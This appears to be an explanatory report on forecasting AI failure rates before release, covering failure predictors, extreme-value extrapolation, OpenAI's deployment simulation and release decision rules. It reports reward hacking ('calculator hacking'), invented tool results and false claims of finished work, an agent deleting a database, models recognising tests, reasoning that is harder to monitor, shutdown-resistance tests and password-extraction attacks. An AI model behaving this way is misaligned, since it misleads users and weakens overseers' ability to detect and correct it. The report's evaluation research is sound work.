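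A predictor helps only if the failures follow a pattern. The paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that perform equally well on average, some of which fail in a pattern. To simplify that example, suppose one car completes every journey on fairly straight roads, which make up 62.5% of journeys, and fails on all winding ones. With a predictor, passengers could avoid using it on winding roads, and every remaining journey would succeed. If another car also completes 62.5% of journeys but its failures follow no pattern, refusing 37.5% of its journeys would leave its success rate unchanged. The first car is a much better product, although an ordinary test would give both the same score.

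Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built predictors of this kind for 15 language models. They used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, or standard test sets. A language model rated each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it demands. For each model, they then trained a simple program to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, using these ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

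Here the AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. It averaged 0.84 when the questions were similar to those used to train the predictor, 0.81 on new types of task and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Someone who knew only a model's average accuracy would give every question the same score, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The predictors' probabilities were also accurate on average, to within about one percentage point on familiar material and four on new benchmarks.

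Suppose an agent fails on 100 tasks out of 1,000, and a person checks the 200 tasks with the highest predicted risk. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the person would catch about 64 of the failures with an AUROC of 0.84 and about 49 with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with about 20 if they checked 200 tasks at random. Even with the predictor, roughly a third to a half of the failures would be missed.

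Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the research appeared in *Nature*, reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be the preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, on questions similar to those used in training. Accuracy is a different measure, and often a less demanding one. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate while identifying none of the failures.

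The questions in this research mostly have right answers and require little independent action from the model. The 18 scales cover abilities and knowledge, but not a model's tendency to break rules or take risks. The results are good evidence that people can predict when a model will get an answer wrong, but weak evidence that they can predict when an agent will take a harmful action, such as deleting a database.

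Average scores are easier to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the differences in scores. They could predict a model's missing score from its other scores with a typical error of 4.6 points. For 27 newly released models, with five known scores each, the typical error was 4.8 points. Such predictions could save a developer a lot of testing, but two models with the same predicted score may fail on completely different questions.

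### Accuracy, reliability and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 original tasks because the others contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

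They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats. They then calculated twelve measures of four qualities: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, which averages the first three qualities, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

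Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but on GAIA several did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund, which would be useful for the refund shop to know.

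To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They checked these ratings for two properties. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and they measured it with AUROC.

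An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed on seven. One reports 70% confidence every time. The other reports 95% on the seven successes and 30% on the three failures. The table compares the two agents on both properties and on the Brier score, which reflects both. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the score by squaring the gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaging the squares over the tasks and subtracting that average from 1.

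| Agent's stated confidence | Calibration (1 is best) | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | Brier score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. The second is less well calibrated but much more useful, because a user who checks every result with confidence below 50% will find all three failures.

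In the real tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On open-ended tasks, then, agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at identifying which answers are wrong. A user who sees that an agent's confidence is accurate on average could easily trust it too much in a particular case.

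Because the agents rated their confidence only after finishing, even ratings that perfectly separated successes from failures would come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Such ratings could help a user decide whether to discard an answer, but the user can't always recover a deleted file. For irreversible actions, a developer needs to predict failure before the agent acts or limit what the agent can do.

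The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not apply to current agents. The study also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and agents built on the same models might have been more reliable with a different setup.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. For example, testers could have reworded an instruction not to delete the database and checked whether the agent still obeyed it. This is plausible for this kind of failure, although the researchers didn't test Replit's agent. It is less convincing if the failure is rare. Running τ-bench's 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if an agent did nothing destructive in any of them, by the rule of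 three it could still act destructively in up to about 2.3% of similar tasks.

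## Forecasting how often failures will happen after release

A developer can't tell from a clean test result whether an agent will do damage in one task in 50 or one in a million. To forecast the rate, the developer has to get more information from each test or make the tests more like real use. A team mostly from Anthropic tried the first approach by measuring how close each test question comes to causing a failure. A team at OpenAI tried the second by having new models continue real conversations.

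### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability*, p, as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. If a model would answer a certain dangerous request once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal and record a pass. Measuring p would show that the model sometimes answers.

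The method uses extreme value theory to estimate the highest values of p in a large deployment from the highest values in a much smaller test. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

Jones and colleagues first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score. Probabilities near zero are hard to compare and none can exceed 1, but the score can take any value, which makes it easier to extrapolate.

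Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b. Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives

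Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.001. For simplicity, the line in this example goes through just these two points.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | −ln p | p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
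| 1,000 | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 5.18 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 3.89 | 0.02 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 2.91 | 0.05 (forecast) |

Each tenfold rise in the number of queries adds 0.29 to the score, which shrinks −ln p by a quarter. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that one query among 100,000 will produce a failure about one time in 50, and someone who tried that query 50 times would have nearly a two in three chance of seeing a failure.

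Jones and colleagues print the formula with the sign of b reversed, so anyone applying the method should use the version derived above. In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4, and the printed version would give a probability of 98% at 10,000 queries instead of 0.6%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

The same line supports other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Another is the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

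1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. If 100,000 independent queries each have a 0.00001 probability of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries as a test and forecast the highest p among up to 90,000 others. They tried this on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions.

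The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were typically wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

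Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tends to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the bias to how the method plots the highest test scores, which tends to make the line too steep.

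In most of these experiments, p was the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this understates the danger. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and searching them for a key term. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query had reached 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

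Sampling that many answers takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate p with fewer samples by steering the model towards the harmful behaviour and then correcting for the steering. Suppose a harmful answer has a one in a million chance of coming from the original model and a one in ten chance of coming from the steered one. Each appearance then counts as 0.00001 of a failure, which is the first probability divided by the second. The answer would appear about 100 times in 1,000 steered replies, for a total of 0.001 failures. Dividing that total by 1,000 replies gives the original rate of one in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous, even in a test.

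Jones and colleagues also applied their method to multiple-choice questions about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set up the assistant, for example as a legal or medical adviser, and forecast how likely the model was to choose the bad option under the worst of up to 90,000 versions of these instructions. The forecasts were off by only about 15% on average. But a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

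All of these experiments simulated deployment with sets of machine-written queries, at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires the line to stay straight over six powers of ten, and they tested it over at most three.

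### When the test lacks the worst kind of query

Even a perfectly straight line can mislead if the test contains none of the queries that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment to show this. Users try to extract a password that a model has been instructed to keep secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that a program has optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, its highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast is far too low.

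The same problem seems to affect real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. One was too low by a factor of about 60, though they chose that example to illustrate a large error.

This result is worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that their queries about each substance came from one model following one set of instructions, which probably made the queries much more alike than real users' messages.

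Scores on common queries may carry no information about the rare ones, so a better forecasting formula wouldn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, use the test scores to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer.

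Such training can also make forecasts more accurate by making the model worse. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the model's highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the training would work on a leading model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

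Deployment simulation avoids the need to invent realistic queries. OpenAI used it for its harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps.

First, the developer picks messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message. If a user sent six messages while planning a trip, the developer might keep the conversation up to the fourth and discard the rest. Second, the new model writes the next reply. Third, an automatic audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. Fourth, the developer settles on a grader for each kind, in practice a language model with written instructions, and uses it to measure how often that misbehaviour occurs in the new replies. This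 rate is the forecast. Fifth, after release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and the coding agent Codex, so the results describe ordinary chat better than other uses.

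The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as making up facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions publicly on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April predictions.

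### How the forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which OpenAI built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. GPT-5.1 broke the harassment rules on 29% of the hard prompts but in only 0.07% of real turns. The second alternative was to assume that each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

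The simulation did well at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 cases, both methods made a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts got it right in 7 (54%).

Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. A test that no model fails is useless for forecasting, but the simulation's advantage in the other categories was modest. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7.

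Across all 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation this high is fairly easy to reach, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others whichever model people use, so almost any sensible forecast will rank them roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

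| Failures per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a failure rate of p and graders then find K failures in N turns, its score is

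−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. On this measure the simulation beat the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so there was no evidence that it was more accurate overall. Its excellent forecast for invented tool results roughly cancelled out its poor one for made-up facts. Even without calculator hacking, its worst miss, the old rates would have come out slightly ahead.

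The simulation predicted failure rates more accurately than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, and in 3 of the 9 others. This is encouraging, because developers care most about the failures that change. But the researchers could identify those 11 categories only after the release, so someone reading the forecast beforehand can't tell whether a predicted change is real or an error in the simulation.

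The comparison with hard prompts favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but this is weak evidence. After seeing the outcomes, the team found mistakes in its data for both alternatives. For example, it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Fixing the mistakes made the simulation look worse, and the team reported the corrected results. The March predictions, the only ones it completed before the release, did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

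Rough forecasts are good enough for many decisions. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 turns with that error would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. But a few forecasts are much less accurate.

### Calculator hacking

*Calculator hacking* is a failure in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

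When Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the problem before release, even though the replayed conversations came from an earlier model that didn't have it. This is the best evidence that deployment simulation can reveal new kinds of failure as well as estimate rates. But it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

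The team also looked for new kinds of failure in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. If its audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, as the team assumed, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind of misaligned behaviour with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. If the audit can miss something that occurs ten times, a higher rate is possible.

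For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. That was more than triple GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had become worse.

To find out why, the researchers separated two sources of error. They first had GPT-5.4 continue real GPT-5.4 conversations in the simulation and compared its replies with its actual behaviour. Since these were GPT-5.4's own conversations, any gap had to come from differences between the simulation's software and the live service. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2 conversations with its simulated replies to GPT-5.4 conversations. The difference measured the error caused by people talking to the two models differently.

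The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the test software and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses. This is plausible for calculator hacking, since a test can reproduce misuse of the browser tool only if the tool works as it does in the live service. They have since corrected the problem, but later forecasts will have to show whether the correction was enough.

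Changes in how people use ChatGPT caused smaller errors. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. Replaying only the most recent conversations might therefore help. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) supports this idea. It found that recent test results predict a model's later performance better than an average over a longer period.

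### Whether models notice the simulation

A forecast is of little use if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of ordinary tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

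The researchers also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for passages about how its developers were overseeing it. They found such passages in 62% to 76% of cases in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. The rate was 0.12% in real conversations and similarly low in simulated ones.

These results are strong evidence that simulated chats look real to GPT-5.2, which makes sense because everything except the last reply is real. They are weaker evidence about later models, which may notice smaller clues. In a September article on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, *Transformer*, a publication about AI, reported that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

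### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent ran a command, this model wrote what the computer would probably have returned. They gave it a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

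They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. A judge, also a version of GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose it 50% of the time.

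When GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions this way, its failure rates were close to those in real use. This is promising, but a continuation can look realistic to a judge and still leave out the rare circumstances in which an agent does serious damage.

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that the new model would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in coding work by OpenAI staff, for instance by making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehavior was minor. The second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and the highest never occurred. For ChatGPT, OpenAI forecast harassment violations in about 56 of every 100,000 turns, before counting the effect of filters outside the model. OpenAI described the method as experimental and acknowledged that its estimates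 were sometimes significantly biased.

OpenAI has kept using the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 staff coding tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers who can't replay ChatGPT users' private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had three newer models continue 100,000 of these chats. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower failure rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

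*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that 95% of the forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. This is surprisingly good for chats that were two or three years old. Using WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one.

The forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as inventing tool results, than for the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are very short, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work. An outside auditor could use WildChat to roughly estimate how often a chatbot will produce hateful content, but not how often a coding agent will mislead its user.

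Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that had also been through Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings were almost identical. This shows that the two tests measure something similar, but not that either predicts failure rates in use, since the other companies' private data wasn't available for comparison. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

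No other developer appears to have published forecasts like OpenAI's and then checked them against real use. Schwarzer and Niekum independently tested the extrapolation method, but nobody seems to have compared its forecasts with failures in a released product.

### What each method can forecast

Deployment simulation can measure only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A service with ten million conversations a day could have dozens of failures a day from a problem too rare to measure this way. Extrapolation is meant for such problems, but its forecasts are less reliable, and it works only for kinds of failure that are already known.

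| | Extrapolation from near misses | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Test queries like those in use, and a way to measure p for each | Recent conversations and a grader for each failure |
| What it forecasts | The worst query, or the chance of at least one failure, among n queries | The number of failures per 100,000 turns |
| Rare failures | Can forecast failures that never occurred in the test | Misses those rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages |
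| New kinds of failure | Cannot find them | Found one in a retrospective test |
| Typical accuracy | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time | Median error of a factor of 1.5, with one error of 21 |
| What researchers checked it against | Up to 90,000 machine-written queries | Real use of three OpenAI models |

A developer could combine the two methods by replaying real conversations to estimate the rates of common failures, then measuring p in the same conversations for a severe failure that never occurred and extrapolating from the highest values. Williams and colleagues suggest a related approach for future versions, in which the developer deliberately samples riskier conversations and then corrects for the skewed sample.

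Neither method can predict which particular answers will fail, so a user who sees a forecast of 35 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns still won't know which answer to distrust.

### Limits that both methods share

Both methods assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But people find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers change their methods once they see what works. In one version of the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, and the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled.

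OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on a single task for a long time. When some staff began using the model, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access. Replaying shorter sessions with earlier models would probably not have revealed failures that arise only after many hours of work.

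Both methods also depend on recognising failures. Suppose 10 turns in every 100,000 contain a real violation, and a grader catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other turns. It will report about 19 violations, nearly twice the true number. Because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, its forecast and its later measurement could both be 19, and the forecast would look accurate despite the error.

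Tests can count responses as failures even when a company's rules allow them. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's hard prompts about hate, but the company found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. Forecasts also depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures after release by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. Both the totals and the comparisons between models changed with the definition, partly because broader definitions also counted gibberish.

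Some kinds of dishonesty are visible only in a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's category for made-up facts, for instance, covers cases where a model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader in the WildChat experiment, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for one category, concealing uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

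Graders may soon have less reasoning to read. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, one of the main contributors to the deployment simulation study, said he was "deeply worried by the trend". If a model stops writing down that it is making something up, the grader will miss those cases both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast would then look accurate even though both it and the measured rate were too low.

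## Deciding whether to release

A developer needs more than an accurate forecast to decide whether to release a system. A failure in 2 of every 100,000 conversations may be acceptable if the failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a wrong drug dose. The decision also depends on how many people will use the system, how fast the developer can withdraw it, and what people lose if they have to wait for it.

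### From a failure rate to a number of people

Suppose a company forecasts that its new assistant will fail in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. It expects 50 million conversations a day, so the forecast implies 1,000 failures a day. If the true rate is five times the forecast, 5,000 conversations will fail each day. If the company takes three days to notice the problem and roll the model back, 15,000 conversations will have failed.

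A fivefold error is realistic. OpenAI's deployment simulations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one forecast was about 21 times too low. An error that large would mean about 63,000 failures in the same three days.

| Quantity | In the example | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate | 2 per 100,000 conversations | Sets the expected number of failures |
| Uncertainty of the forecast | True rate up to five times higher | Multiplies that number |
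| Volume of use | 50 million conversations a day | Makes rare failures common |
| Time to detect and undo | Three days | Sets how long failures continue |
| Severity | A rude reply or a permanent injury | Sets the harm per failure |
| Reversibility | An apology may repair one but not the other | Decides whether a rollback is enough |
| Benefit forgone by waiting | $50,000 a day | Sets the price of delay |

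The last figure assumes that the new version's improvements are worth a tenth of a cent per conversation. If fixing the failure would take a week, delaying the release until then would cost $350,000.

If each failure is a rude reply that does $1 of harm, 15,000 of them cost $15,000, and the company should release the model and fix it later. But if one failure in 1,000 permanently injures someone, 15 people will be injured, and rolling back the model won't undo their injuries. At $1 million per injury, the harm is $15 million. Even if the original forecast is right, three people will be injured, which would cost $3 million, so the company should fix the model first. These prices are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than eight to change that answer.

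A faster rollback can help as much as a better forecast. If the company could withdraw the model in three hours instead of three days, there would be only about 625 failures even with the fivefold error. A limited trial also limits failures, by reducing the volume of use. Neither helps much with slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the company might not notice for months.

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to fix the problem or learn something that could change the decision. Releasing the same model with the same protections a month later mostly postpones the harm.

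### Why averages mislead about catastrophes

The calculation above uses *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This works well for rude replies, because there are thousands of them and the actual total will be close to the expected total, but badly for an unlikely disaster that could kill a million people.

One problem is that the answer depends almost entirely on a guess that no test before release could settle. Suppose the company's experts are 90% sure that a release has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing such a disaster, but think there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The average risk is about 1 in 100,000, which gives about ten expected deaths, and the pessimistic possibility accounts for 99% of them. If the experts gave that possibility a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the expected deaths would fall to about one.

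A company also can't correct a mistake that leads to a catastrophe. If it underestimates the number of rude replies, it will find out within days and can do better next time. But if it underestimates the chance of an attack on the power grid, it may find out only when the attack happens, and it couldn't compensate the victims.

The company can set a limit on the risk of catastrophe and then use expected value to choose among the options that stay within it. It still needs a rough estimate of the risk, but it can no longer justify a small chance of disaster by pointing to a large number of satisfied customers.

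### Five decision rules

Suppose the company in the example has set a limit of 1 failure per 100,000 conversations. Its current model fails 3 times per 100,000 and a rival's model fails 4 times. The new model fails 2 times, which is over the limit but better than anything people can use now. Whether the company should release it depends on whether its rule is to stay within the limit or to improve on the models already available.

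Under a fixed threshold, a company should not release a model if its predicted failure rate is above a set limit. A limit set before testing is hard to relax when a launch date is close, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. But the number is usually somewhat arbitrary, and a model that scores just under it may be no safer than one that scores just over, especially when the forecast could be wrong by a factor of five. The company can also change the test, which makes it harder to tell whether the standard has moved. Such changes are sometimes necessary. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some versions of its model had found a label in the test files that gave away how many answers were correct.

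A company could instead require the new model to be no worse than the last one. This rule would allow the release. The company would only need to compare the two models, which is easier than estimating an absolute failure rate accurately, and it would avoid blocking a better model and leaving people with a worse one. However, the rule is sound only if the last model was acceptable. Small declines can also add up. If each release is 10% worse than the one before, too little for the tests to detect, the tenth release will fail about 2.6 times as often as the model the company started with. And if a model fails half as often but people use it three times as much, the number of failures still rises by half.

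Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that from what is already available, including rivals' products. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects few people. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework accounts for this by letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but every developer can use it, so ten companies could each release a dangerous model, cite the other nine, and not consider themselves responsible.

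Cost-benefit analysis is the only one of the five approaches that puts a price on delaying release, and its result here depends on whether the failures are rude replies or injuries. It requires the company to state the value it places on an injury, which is uncomfortable but better than leaving it unstated. Its weakness is that the benefits are easier to measure than the harms and go largely to the company doing the analysis. It also handles catastrophes badly, for the reasons above.

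A precautionary rule requires the developer to show that serious harm is unlikely before releasing anything. It would block the new model if the failures cause injuries. Like Kolt's advice to give more weight to worst cases, it works best for irreversible harm that is hard to estimate. If applied to everything, it would prevent nearly all releases, because testing cannot prove that a model is safe. It can also cause harm by keeping an older, more dangerous model in use.

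Developers can apply different rules to different kinds of failure. Precaution or a strict threshold seems sensible for irreversible harm, and cost-benefit analysis for ordinary failures. Any decline from the previous model should at least prompt an investigation.

### What the companies' frameworks require

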